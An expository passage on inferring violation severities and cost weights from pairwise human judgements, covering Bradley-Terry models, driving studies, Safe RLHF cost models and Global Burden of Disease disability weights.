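*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from logistic noise on the difference between two scores. One can also give each option its own noise, as Thurstone did. *Ludometrics* (2018), a study of luck in games, uses the skewed extreme-value distribution for that noise, because the difference between two independent draws from it is logistic.

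The logistic curve resembles the normal curve but has slightly fatter tails. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report that models based on the two curves usually give very similar fits. They trace the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the logistic curve, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

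Suppose 73% of people judge violation 2 worse than violation 1, and 88% judge violation 3 worse than violation 2. The odds are $73/27 \approx 2.7$ and $88/12 \approx 7.3$, and their logarithms are about 1 and 2. With $\beta$ set to 1, these logarithms are the gaps in cost, so the gap between violations 1 and 3 must be about 3. The model therefore predicts that a fraction $\sigma(3)$ of people, about 95%, will judge violation 3 worse than violation 1. Equivalently, the odds multiply, giving $2.7 \times 7.3$, or about 20 to 1. Thurstone's version predicts 96%, and it would take well over a thousand answers to tell the two predictions apart.

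Real votes never line up perfectly, so researchers look for the costs that make all the votes together most probable. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of people who judged violation $i$ worse than violation $j$. If all the answers are independent, the likelihood of the whole set is

$$L(C) = \prod_{i \neq j} \sigma\big(\beta(C_i - C_j)\big)^{n_{ij}},$$

and its logarithm is

$$\log L(C) = \sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij} \log \sigma\big(\beta(C_i - C_j)\big).$$

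The log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so a computer can find the maximum by moving steadily uphill. Zermelo also supplied a procedure for this. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the procedure always converges but can be slow, and that a newer variant is usually faster. At the maximum, the model's expected number of "worse" votes for each violation equals the number it received. The formula contains only cost differences multiplied by $\beta$, so the votes don't determine the zero point or the unit of the costs.

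### When a prediction fails

Suppose only 80% of people judge violation 3 worse than violation 1, instead of the predicted 95%. The log-odds for that pair are 1.4 instead of 3, and no three severity values can reproduce all three choice frequencies. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the general rule that a single scale fits the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back gives $1 + 2 - 1.4 = 1.6$.

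Sampling error can also produce a non-zero sum. With 100 answers per pair, a sum of 1.6 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 24 answers per pair, the average in the driving study by Helou and colleagues, the same sum is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence against the model.

If chance is ruled out, something in the model is wrong, but the failed prediction doesn't show what. People may judge different pairs by different standards, such as injury in one and illegality in another, in which case badness has more than one dimension. The votes may also combine groups of people with different scales, or some differences may be harder to see than others.

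Xing works out what happens when some differences are harder to notice than others, so that the noise parameter varies from pair to pair. A 50–50 vote can then mean that two violations are equally bad, or that one is far worse and nobody noticed. The second possibility is a concern with the driving videos because the old simulator didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

This kind of noise can put the scale in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is worse than B and B is worse than C, but people find it hard to see how bad A is. For instance, 60% might judge A worse than B, 60% A worse than C, and 88% B worse than C. If 100 people answer each question, A gets 120 "worse" votes, B gets 128 and C gets 52. When every pair gets the same number of answers, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total votes, so it ranks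 B as the worst.

In the homicide and rape anomaly, too, the rest of the table outweighs the majority in the direct comparison. Inattention is one possible cause, but the students may instead have found it hard to compare the two worst crimes on the list, or the votes may have been a fluke.

Xing tested whether a single scale fits votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Even the best single scale left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, measured as a sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would rarely leave as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

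The misfit was nevertheless tiny. The best single scale lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit, and part of that loss was noise. Counting ties as half a vote for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also covered many different prompts and people, so they don't show that any individual was inconsistent. They concern the quality of chatbots, and judgements of rule violations may not fit a single scale equally well.

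### From scoring violations to scoring rules

So far each violation has had its own cost. This works for a list of 19 crimes but not for driving, because no two drives break the rules in quite the same way, and a car needs to evaluate drives that nobody has voted on. The solution is to put the additive formula for the cost of a trajectory into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P(\tau_1 \text{ judged worse})}{P(\tau_2 \text{ judged worse})} = \sum_i \theta_i \big( v_i(\tau_1) - v_i(\tau_2) \big), \qquad \theta_i = \beta w_i.$$

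This is a logistic regression that predicts the person's binary answer from the differences in violation scores. Each fitted coefficient $\theta_i$ is rule $i$'s cost weight multiplied by the noise parameter.

The original Bradley-Terry model is a special case. *Ludometrics* explains that it is a logistic regression in which the predictors for each comparison are 1 for one option, −1 for the other, and 0 for all the rest. Developers of language models use the same method with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model, the program that scores answers, as logistic regression on reward differences.

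Suppose the regression for the narrow road returns 0.8 per metre over the centre line and 4 per metre of missing clearance. Trajectory A goes 1 m over the line, which contributes 0.8. Trajectory B is 0.5 m short of the required clearance, which contributes 2. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that $\sigma(1.2) \approx 77\%$ of people will judge B worse. The exchange rate is $4 / 0.8 = 5$, and the noise parameter cancels out of it.

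The regression should have no constant term, because a constant would make the trajectory in the first position more or less likely to lose, whatever it did. Helou and colleagues left out the constant when they fitted their 14 rules to the votes on simulated drives.

Their coefficients would still be hard to read as cost weights, because the team reduced the votes on each pair to a single label before fitting. A pair that split 13 to 7 counted as much as one that split 33 to 1. The model can learn which drive people prefer from these labels, but the overall size of its coefficients no longer reflects how consistently people chose. Some of this information survived indirectly, since the model's confidence about a pair had a correlation of 0.66 with the annotators' agreement on it, presumably because drives that differ a lot in their violations tend to produce both confident predictions and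 lopsided votes.

Helou and colleagues also used a standard penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero, which tends to shrink the weights of rarely broken rules the most. Both choices are sensible for the team's aim of predicting preferences. A researcher who wants to measure how severe each violation is should fit the individual votes and check how much the penalty changes the exchange rates.

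### What the comparisons must contain

Putting all violations on one severity scale requires comparisons that connect them. If people compare property crimes with each other and violent crimes with each other, but never a property crime with a violent crime, their choices give two separate scales. Adding the same amount to every severity on one of those scales would not change the predictions for any pair that people compared.

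Hamilton and colleagues quote a condition, published by Ford in 1957, for the fit to give finite numbers. However one divides the options into two groups, it is not enough that people compared the groups; someone must have preferred an option in each group to one in the other. If everybody judges every violent crime worse than every property crime, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, and the fit never settles on a finite number.

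In the driving data, people only compared drives through the same scene, so the 92 scenes form at least 92 separate groups, with no comparisons between them. Bradley-Terry scores for individual drives therefore can't show whether a bad drive through one scene is worse than a bad drive through another. The regression on rules can, because it applies the same weight to a metre of missing clearance in every scene.

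The regression has a requirement of its own, which is that the violation scores must vary independently within pairs. On the narrow road, steering further left gives the pedestrian more room and takes the car further over the line. Suppose that in every pair, the trajectory that goes an extra metre over the line leaves exactly half a metre more clearance. For each such metre, the log-odds change by

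$$\theta_{line} - 0.5\,\theta_{ped},$$

and the votes can determine only this combination. Coefficients of 0.8 and 4 give −1.2, but so do 3.8 and 10. The exchange rate is 5 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second, and more votes on the same kind of pair won't distinguish them. The researcher has to change the road, for instance by making it wider or by moving the pedestrian.

Only the difference between the two trajectories in a pair matters. If both cars in every pair exceed the speed limit by the same amount, speeding cancels out of each comparison, and the votes contain no information about its weight, even if every drive in the dataset breaks the limit.

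In the driving study, Helou and colleagues found that violations of most rules were uncorrelated. Some correlations were unavoidable, since a car that hits a pedestrian has also come too close to her. Collisions were also fairly rare, which may help explain why the logistic regression preferred a drive that hit a pedestrian to one that hit another vehicle, when most annotators preferred the opposite. The other violations in the two drives may have determined the model's choice, or the regression may have estimated the weight for hitting pedestrians badly. A researcher should check the uncertainty of each weight before letting a car use it.

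Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, combine the two requirements into one measure of connectivity. When each option has its own score, it measures how well the comparisons link the options together. When the score is a weighted sum, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. For rules, this is the amount of variation in the combination of score differences that varies least. The measure is zero in the narrow-road example, and the paper's upper bound on the estimation error grows as the measure shrinks.

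In the team's experiments on artificial data, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to improve connectivity helped only when the scores were far enough apart. When they were nearly equal, the model still got the order wrong.

### Violations that vary more than others

The Bradley-Terry model uses a single noise parameter for all pairs, which corresponds to Thurstone's assumption of equal spreads. This assumption might fail when some violations are described less precisely than others. "Exceeds the limit by 5 km/h" describes nearly the same thing every time, while "passes too close to a pedestrian" covers anything from a mild discourtesy to nearly killing someone. People judging the second phrase will imagine different cases, so their impressions of it will vary more.

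Suppose 80% of people judge one violation worse than another. If both violations have a spread of 1, they are 1.2 apart by Thurstone's formula. If one has a spread of 2, they are 1.9 apart. A researcher who assumed both spreads were 1 in the second case would understate the gap by more than a third.

Pina-Sánchez and Gosling, in *Enhancing the Measurement of Sentence Severity through Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, tested the assumption on criminal sentences in England and Wales. They listed 18 sentences, ranging from an absolute discharge to three months in prison, and met for four hours with six experts, including practitioners, policy-makers and an academic. The experts discussed 30 pairs of sentences whose order was in doubt. They agreed by discussion, not by vote, on how often one sentence would be harsher than the other, given the variety of conditions a court can attach to a sentence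 and of offenders who receive it.

The experts then estimated how widely each sentence varies in severity, as a percentage of the severity of a medium community order, which can include unpaid work or a curfew. They estimated a range of 37.5% for fines, 25% for short immediate prison terms, and 175% for a 12-month prison term suspended for two years. The range for the suspended term is wide because some offenders never go to prison, while others serve the time on top of other conditions.

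Pina-Sánchez and Gosling fitted the scale once with equal spreads and once with these estimates. The order of the 18 sentences hardly changed. Only the 12-month suspended sentence and three months of immediate prison swapped places. But the distances changed a great deal:

| Gap between | Equal spreads | Unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Band A and band C fines | 4.06 | 2.27 |
| Low and medium community orders | 1.07 | 5.79 |
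| One and three months in prison | 4.58 | 0.85 |

The last row had large consequences because the team extrapolated linearly from the first three months to longer terms. A 20-year sentence scored 560 with equal spreads and 116 with unequal ones. This sensitivity is a problem for violation costs, because a car that weighs half a metre of clearance against a metre over the line needs the distances between severities as well as their order.

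The second scale may still be wrong. The experts judged a low community order harsher than a band D fine 55% of the time, so the two are nearly equal. They judged a medium order harsher than a low one every time, but harsher than the fine only 75% of the time. Thurstone's formula can't reproduce this pattern, because a medium order that is always judged harsher than a low one should almost always be judged harsher than a fine nearly equal to the low one. The second scale implies this, which contradicts the experts' 75%.

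This is probably because a medium order resembles a low one with more demanding conditions, so nobody would think it milder. The medium order dominates the low one in harshness, much as B′ was plainly worse than B on the narrow road, so the answer can be unanimous even if the gap is small. The formula assumes that impressions of the two orders vary independently, but an offender who finds one hard to bear will presumably find the other hard too. Any study that mixes dilemma pairs with dominated pairs could have this problem.

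### Whether the costs add up

Additivity implies that the severity of one violation doesn't depend on which other rules the trajectory breaks. If 77% of people judge B worse than A on the narrow road, about 77% should still do so when asked again with both cars also exceeding the speed limit by the same amount. If that share changes, perhaps because passing close to someone seems much worse at high speed, the two rules interact and the regression needs an extra term for the combination.

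The driving study offers a rougher test. Helou and colleagues compared the additive regression with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and can capture interactions between rules. The regression predicted the preferred drive in 79.1% of pairs, and the forest in 82.3%. This 3.2-point gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each figure, so the forest's advantage is modest and uncertain. The forest may also have done better by capturing nonlinear effects of single rules, such as a second metre over the line being worse than the first. Such effects wouldn't be evidence against adding the contributions of different rules.

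Additive costs therefore seem to be a decent approximation for these drives. But accuracy depends only on which drive the model prefers, so a model with a badly wrong exchange rate will still get most pairs right if most pairs are lopsided. The regression was right on 90.4% of the pairs where the annotators agreed most, but on only 54.3% of those where they were most divided. No model could do very well on the divided pairs, because the votes were close to even, but those are also the pairs where the exchange rate matters most.

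### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

None of these assumptions holds exactly, and the software returns a set of weights regardless. Pukdee and colleagues prove what those weights are. With enough data, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model that minimises

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} m_{ij}\, D\big(p_{ij} \,\big\|\, \sigma(C_i - C_j)\big),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is how often people compared the pair, $p_{ij}$ is the true proportion who judge $i$ worse, $\beta$ is set to 1, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the model's probability matches the true one. If some set of costs matches every proportion, the fit finds it, however often each pair appears. If none does, the fit has to compromise, and it gives more weight to the pairs that people saw more often.

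With Xing's three violations, B comes out worst when each pair gets the same number of answers. If the researcher asks about the pair A and B twice as often as about the other two pairs, A comes out worst. The people and their opinions are the same, but the ranking changes because the researcher changed the mix of questions.

In the driving data, breaches of the lane and vehicle-clearance rules far outnumbered collisions. To the extent that the additive model is wrong, its weights will fit these common violations better than the serious ones. Helou and colleagues mention giving collision pairs more weight to increase the models' emphasis on safety. That would probably move the rule weights in the desired direction, but the weights would then reflect the team's priorities as well as the crowd's answers. Software that picks informative pairs during the study also changes the mix of questions,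 so two studies of the same population could produce different exchange rates.

A scale can fit the choices well without measuring only severity. Xing points out that a general bias, such as a liking for concise answers, can fit a single scale perfectly and become part of the score. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model must fit if the winner and loser of each pair are drawn independently from two separate sources. Suppose a developer takes the acceptable answers from a careful language model and the violations from a careless one, and labels each pair by its source. The fitted severity score of an answer then measures how much more often the careless model produces it than the careful one does. A dangerous answer that both models give equally often would get the same score as a harmless one that both give equally often.

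## The zero point and the unit of the scale

A Bradley-Terry model predicts votes using only the differences between costs, so adding the same number to every cost leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose costs of 1, 2 and 4 for a mild, a serious and a grave violation predict the votes perfectly. Costs of 11, 12 and 14 then predict them equally well. The ratio of the grave cost to the mild cost is 4 in the first set and about 1.3 in the second, so the votes don't support the claim that the grave violation is four times as bad as the mild one.

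The unit is arbitrary too. The model multiplies every difference in cost by the noise parameter, so doubling all the costs and halving $\beta$ changes nothing:

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(2C_1 - 2C_2) = \beta\,(C_1 - C_2).$$

The same votes could come from people who see small differences in severity and choose carefully, or from people who see large differences and choose carelessly, so researchers often fix the scale by setting $\beta$ to 1. One unit is then the difference in severity at which 73% of people agree on which trajectory is worse.

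Comparisons do determine the relative sizes of the gaps. On both scales, the gap between serious and grave is twice the gap between mild and serious. Likewise, warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the change from 10 °C to 15 °C, even though 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

A car that must commit exactly one of the three violations can use either set of costs to decide, even when it has to weigh risks. Suppose it must choose between the serious violation for certain and an even chance of the mild or the grave one. The average costs are 2 and 2.5 on the first scale and 12 and 12.5 on the second, so the certain violation is better on both. But the scales can disagree when costs are added up. Three mild violations have a total cost of 3 on the first scale, which is less than the cost of one grave violation, 4. On the second scale the three mild violations total 33, which is more than the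 grave violation's 14.

### What unlimited answers would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how much of a reward function a program can recover from various kinds of data. Their results carry over to costs, since a cost is a negative reward. They assume unlimited answers and a known noise parameter, yet even then some changes to the reward leave every comparison of whole trajectories as it was. To make such a change, give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, and add

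$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel out except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which belongs to the starting state. If all starting states have the same $\Phi$, every total shifts by the same amount and the votes stay the same. So the votes leave the zero point open. They also don't settle which step of a trajectory should carry the cost, for example whether the penalty for crossing the line belongs to the moment when the car leaves its lane or the moment when it returns.

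The shift disappears if people also compare fragments of trajectories, including an empty one in which nothing happens, because the total for an empty trajectory is zero by definition. But it would be hard to get useful answers from comparisons with the empty trajectory, because presumably everyone would call a near miss worse than nothing happening, and a unanimous answer doesn't show how much worse.

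If people always picked the trajectory with the lower cost, researchers could learn only the order of the costs from their choices. That order would stay the same if, for example, every cost were multiplied by the same positive number. Mistakes help researchers estimate the gaps between costs because, under the model, people make more mistakes when two costs are close. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Researchers also rarely know the noise parameter, so in practice the unit remains undetermined.

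The remaining ambiguity matters only if it affects how a designer uses the result. Doubling an entire reward function, for instance, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But a designer usually has to subtract the learned violation penalties from a separate reward for completing the task, and doubling only the penalties can make a car much more cautious.

### Ratios of cost weights

The additive formula removes some of this freedom because it gives a trajectory with no violations a cost of zero. In the earlier narrow-road regression, the weights were 0.8 per metre over the centre line and 4 per metre of missing clearance. With these weights, the cost of trajectory B (0.5 m of missing clearance) is 1.2 higher than that of trajectory A (1 m over the line). If we add 10 to both weights, B has a cost of 7 and A has a cost of 10.8. The model then predicts that most people will judge A worse, which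 contradicts the votes, so we can rule out this shift. We can still multiply both weights by the same positive number, but their ratio stays at 5. The claim that a metre of missing clearance is five times as bad as a metre over the line therefore has support that the claim "four times as bad" did not have.

Comparisons between trajectories can fix the zero point because the amounts of violation vary. In Thurstone's list of crimes, every question compared exactly one offence with one other, so a constant added to every offence's severity always cancelled. A researcher with a list of violations can also fix the zero point by asking people to compare bundles, such as two burglaries against one robbery. The number of burglaries then serves as a violation score.

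These ratios depend on the assumption that badness grows in proportion to the violation score. Suppose the badness of crossing the line is actually the square of the distance in metres, while missing clearance has a badness of 5 per metre. If every car that crosses the line in a study does so by 0.5 m, each crossing has a badness of 0.25, so the regression gives a weight of 0.5 per metre and an exchange rate of 10. If the cars in another study cross by 2 m, each crossing has a badness of 4, so the weight is 2 per metre and the exchange rate is 2.5. The same people could produce both rates without changing their opinions. The two studies would agree if the researchers squared the line score before fitting.

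The zero point also depends on the distance at which the rule starts to count a violation. If a rule requires 1.5 m of clearance but people only mind when a car passes within 1 m, the formula penalises an extra half a metre. A vote between drives that pass at 0.8 m and 0.6 m can't reveal this, because the difference is 0.2 m under either threshold. To detect it, the researcher includes pairs in which only one drive breaks the rule and adds a regression term that equals 1 whenever a drive breaks the rule at all. A coefficient clearly below zero suggests that the rule starts counting too early, and one clearly above zero means that even a tiny violation carries a fixed penalty.

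### What a violation is worth in lost time

Ratios between rules don't show how much progress on the task a violation is worth. If delay also matters, the log-odds that people judge $\tau_1$ worse than $\tau_2$ are

$$\sum_i \theta_i \big(v_i(\tau_1) - v_i(\tau_2)\big) + \theta_{time}\big(t(\tau_1) - t(\tau_2)\big),$$

where $t$ is the duration of the drive in seconds. When both drives take equally long, as on the narrow road, the last term is zero for any value of $\theta_{time}$. Such votes are equally compatible with a car that crosses the line to save one second and a car that waits an hour to avoid crossing it.

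Varying the delay within pairs solves this problem. For example, a van might be blocking the lane. In one drive, the car passes it immediately and goes 1 m over the line. In the other, the car waits 5 seconds while the van pulls in a little, then passes it going only 0.5 m over the line. If the votes split evenly, the extra half metre over the line is as bad as 5 seconds of delay, so a full metre is as bad as 10 seconds.

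If the designer already has a reward function for the task, such as one point for every second saved, the regression can include the difference in reward between the two drives. The coefficient on this difference estimates $\beta$, because the designer knows the scale of the reward. Dividing the other coefficients by it gives every cost weight in points of reward. For example, if the coefficients are 0.08 per point and 0.8 per metre over the line, the cost weight is 10 points per metre. This method still requires pairs that differ in reward, and it assumes that the annotators value time at the rate set in the reward function.

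### A borderline answer as the zero

Research on language models usually gets its zero point from a safety label. In an early example, *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to label each answer to a prompt as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violation. The annotators then ranked answers to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. They labelled each answer on its own, so a pair could be a dilemma pair, with both answers unsafe.

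The team then trained a cost model, a neural network that assigns each answer $y$ a cost $C(y)$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotators judged more harmful, $y_l$ is the other one, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first expectation is the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood. The second pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

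Dai and colleagues show that each label amounts to a comparison. Imagine an answer $y_0$ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. An annotator who labels $y$ unsafe has in effect judged it more harmful than $y_0$, and the model gives this judgement a probability of

$$\sigma\big(C(y) - C(y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y)\big).$$

A safe label is the opposite judgement, with probability $\sigma(-C(y))$. Nobody ever has to write the borderline answer.

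The safety labels fix the zero. If two unsafe answers have costs of 1 and 3 and a safe one has a cost of −1, adding 10 to all three leaves the comparisons unchanged. But the safe answer now has a cost of 9, and the model gives its label a probability of about 1 in 8,000. The labels can fix the zero only if some answers are labelled safe and others unsafe. If the annotators call everything unsafe, raising all the costs always improves the fit. In later rounds of training, the team added a small penalty on squared costs, which keeps the costs finite even then, but it pulls the zero toward a point that has nothing to do with safety.

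The safety labels also give all the prompts the same zero, at the border between safe and unsafe answers. Annotators only compared answers to the same prompt, so the rankings alone would leave each prompt with its own zero, as the votes did for each of the 92 driving scenes.

However, this zero marks the limit of what annotators accept, so an answer on the border may still be somewhat harmful. Suppose a minor lapse has a true severity of 1 and people accept anything up to 2. Measured from that limit, the lapse has a severity of −1. Three such lapses then add up to −3 and look safer than one, although their true total is 3, which is more than people should accept. A researcher who wants to add violations up needs a zero that means no violation.

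The unit still depends on the noise, because an answer has a cost of 1 if 73% of annotators would label it unsafe. The loss also assumes that labels and rankings are equally noisy, and they may not be. Over three rounds of training, the cost models predicted 85% to 96% of the safety labels but only 74% to 76% of the rankings. Annotators may label more consistently than they rank, or many answers may be easy to label because they lie far from the border between safe and unsafe.

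*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset from the same university, contains labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and preferences for 166,800 pairs of answers. It adds three severity grades. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair.

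The grades in effect add two more borders above the one between safe and unsafe. They put the borders in order but don't show how far apart they are, so they can't tell us how many times worse severe harm is than minor harm. The team used the grades to train a separate filter for harmful content, while the cost model learned only from the safe and unsafe labels. (The loss printed in the paper also lacks the comparison term, presumably by mistake, since the text describes both.)

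Ji and colleagues also checked whether the cost model's zero point separates safe answers from unsafe ones. They asked people to grade the safety of answers on a short numerical scale, where grades up to 3 meant unsafe, and compared the grades with the model's scores. A score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, as it should. This is reassuring, although the model had already learned from human labels based on much the same distinction.

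### Holding the average cost below a limit

Once the scale has a zero, a developer can set a limit on cost instead of choosing an exchange rate between harm and helpfulness. The rankings in *Safe RLHF* couldn't have provided an exchange rate, because annotators judged harm and helpfulness separately. Dai and colleagues trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%.

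For comparison, the team trained models on the helpfulness reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 worked better, but the resulting models still did worse in GPT-4's ratings than those trained with a limit on the average cost. The researchers set that limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and they chose the −3 without input from annotators.

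The team originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. But a very safe answer at −5 can then offset a harmful one at 3. The amount of harm the limit allows therefore depends on how far below zero the safe answers lie, even though their labels show only that they are safe.

Later methods kept the borderline answer and looked for better ways to enforce the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats each safety label as a comparison with a reference answer, and counts an answer as safe if its cost is at most zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also builds on *Safe RLHF*, but objects that the original gives no formal guarantee about how likely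 the trained model is to meet its constraint.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) apply the idea to simulated control tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Their reference is an imaginary trajectory whose true cost equals the unknown safety limit. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model ranks costs well but can get their absolute values wrong, which matters when the constraint is on an average. Suppose four trajectories have true costs of −1, −1, −1 and 7, measured from the limit. Their average is 1, so the behaviour is unsafe. If a model gets the first three costs right but gives the last trajectory a cost of 2, it still ranks all four correctly and labels each one correctly as safe or unsafe. However, its average is −0.25, so it wrongly classes the behaviour as safe.

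Li and colleagues expect such extreme costs in practice because one accident often leads to others, as when a robot hits an obstacle and ends up in more danger. A trajectory with a cost of 2 should look worse than one with a cost of −1 to 95% of people, and a trajectory with a cost of 7 should look worse to 99.97%. In a small dataset, both comparisons are likely to produce near-unanimous votes, which give little evidence of how extreme the worst case is. This is compatible with the proof by Skalse and colleagues, which assumes unlimited answers. Li and colleagues' remedy includes a "dead zone" in the loss that pushes unsafe trajectories further above zero.

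### Accepting or rejecting whole trajectories

Some methods use labels without comparisons. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) train a program on trajectories labeled only as acceptable or unacceptable. In their example, a car leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed, but the same deviation on a clear road at high speed is not, so a fixed cost and a fixed limit are hard to write down. A person can still judge whether the whole drive was acceptable.

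*TraCeS* has to work out which steps led to a rejection. It assumes that once a trajectory has broken the constraint, nothing later can undo the violation. A neural network estimates a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step, and the probability that the whole trajectory is acceptable is their product:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\log P(\text{accept}) = \sum_t \big(-\log p_t\big).$$

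If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the probability of acceptance is their product, about 0.49, and the middle step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The negative logarithms of the factors are 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, and they can be added like penalties. A step that doesn't make rejection more likely has a factor of 1, so it adds zero.

This scale has a meaningful zero, but it measures how strongly a step predicts rejection, not how bad the step is. If a step is also common in accepted trajectories, the network attributes almost none of the violation to it, even if it contributed. Low and colleagues describe the step values as substitutes that are useful for control, and don't claim to recover the hidden true costs. They tested the program on 12 simulated tasks, using labels generated from a cost and a threshold that it was not given. It still learned to respect the constraint,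 and they only had to specify what share of trajectories should be acceptable, typically 90%. Good control thus doesn't require a correct severity scale. In a dilemma, however, people may reject both trajectories, and the labels then give little help in choosing between them.

Accept-or-reject labels reveal more if we can measure how far each trajectory breaks each rule. Suppose people reject a drive when its total cost exceeds a tolerance $b$, with some logistic noise. Then

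$$\log \frac{P(\text{reject})}{P(\text{accept})} = \beta\Big(\sum_i w_i v_i - b\Big) = \sum_i \theta_i v_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_0 = \beta b.$$

The regression on pairs should have no constant term, but this one needs it because dividing $\theta_i$ by $\theta_0$ gives the cost weight as a fraction of the tolerance. With coefficients of 0.8 and 4 and a constant of 2, people accept at most 2.5 m over the line or 0.5 m of missing clearance. On the resulting scale, zero is a drive without violations and one is the most violation that people will accept.

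That unit may not be stable. A stricter group of people would have a smaller tolerance, so the same violation would get a higher number. The tolerance may also depend on what else the car could have done. Many people would accept a car crossing the centre line to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but not on an empty road.

### How many minor violations equal one grave one

The most direct way to find a ratio is to ask people for it. If someone considers seven mild violations exactly as bad as one grave one, the grave one is seven times as bad under the additive formula. Combined with a scale from paired comparisons, one such answer fixes the zero point for every violation on the list.

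Take the scores 1, 2 and 4 again, and let $a$ be the constant that we have to add to each to get costs with a true zero. The answer "seven" means that

$$4 + a = 7\,(1 + a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = -0.5.$$

The costs of the mild, serious and grave violations are 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Starting from 11, 12 and 14 gives $a = -10.5$ and the same three costs. The question didn't include the serious violation, but the costs imply that it is three times as bad as the mild one. The researcher can test this prediction with another question. If people answer that six mild violations equal a serious one, either the answers are unreliable or the costs don't add up in the way the formula assumes. Someone who insists that no number of mild violations could equal a grave one gives no ratio.

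Health researchers ask this question in several ways. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* describes trade-offs in years of life or in numbers of people, and the standard gamble, which weighs a risk of death against an improvement in health. A gamble for a self-driving car could offer a choice between a certain mild violation and a one-in-seven chance of a grave violation, with no violation otherwise. If a person finds these equally bad and judges a risk by its average severity, she again considers the grave violation seven times as bad as the mild one. Skalse and colleagues include the classical result that choices between gambles leave both the zero and the unit of the scale open, so the ratio comes from including "no violation" as an outcome and setting its severity to zero.

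### Thirty thousand people and the weight of an illness

The largest test of this approach is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. The study assigns every condition a disability weight on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the 1996 weights came from ten experts, while recent revisions draw on over 60,000 members of the public.

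The change began with Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They surveyed 30,230 people in 167 countries, through an open web survey and household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. For each question, respondents read brief descriptions of two people's health problems and said which person was healthier. The team found highly consistent results across very different cultures.

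These comparisons put the conditions on a scale with no fixed zero or unit, so the study also used equivalence questions. Respondents judged which of two health programmes did more good: one that saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, or one that saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong illness that doesn't kill. The fatal illness has a weight of 1. If the programmes seem equal when the second helps $n$ people, then $1000 \times 1 = n \times w$, and the lifelong illness has a weight of $w = 1000/n$. The offered numbers cover weights from 0.67 down to 0.1. Each respondent saw one number, chosen at random, and researchers inferred the weight from how the answers shifted as the number grew.

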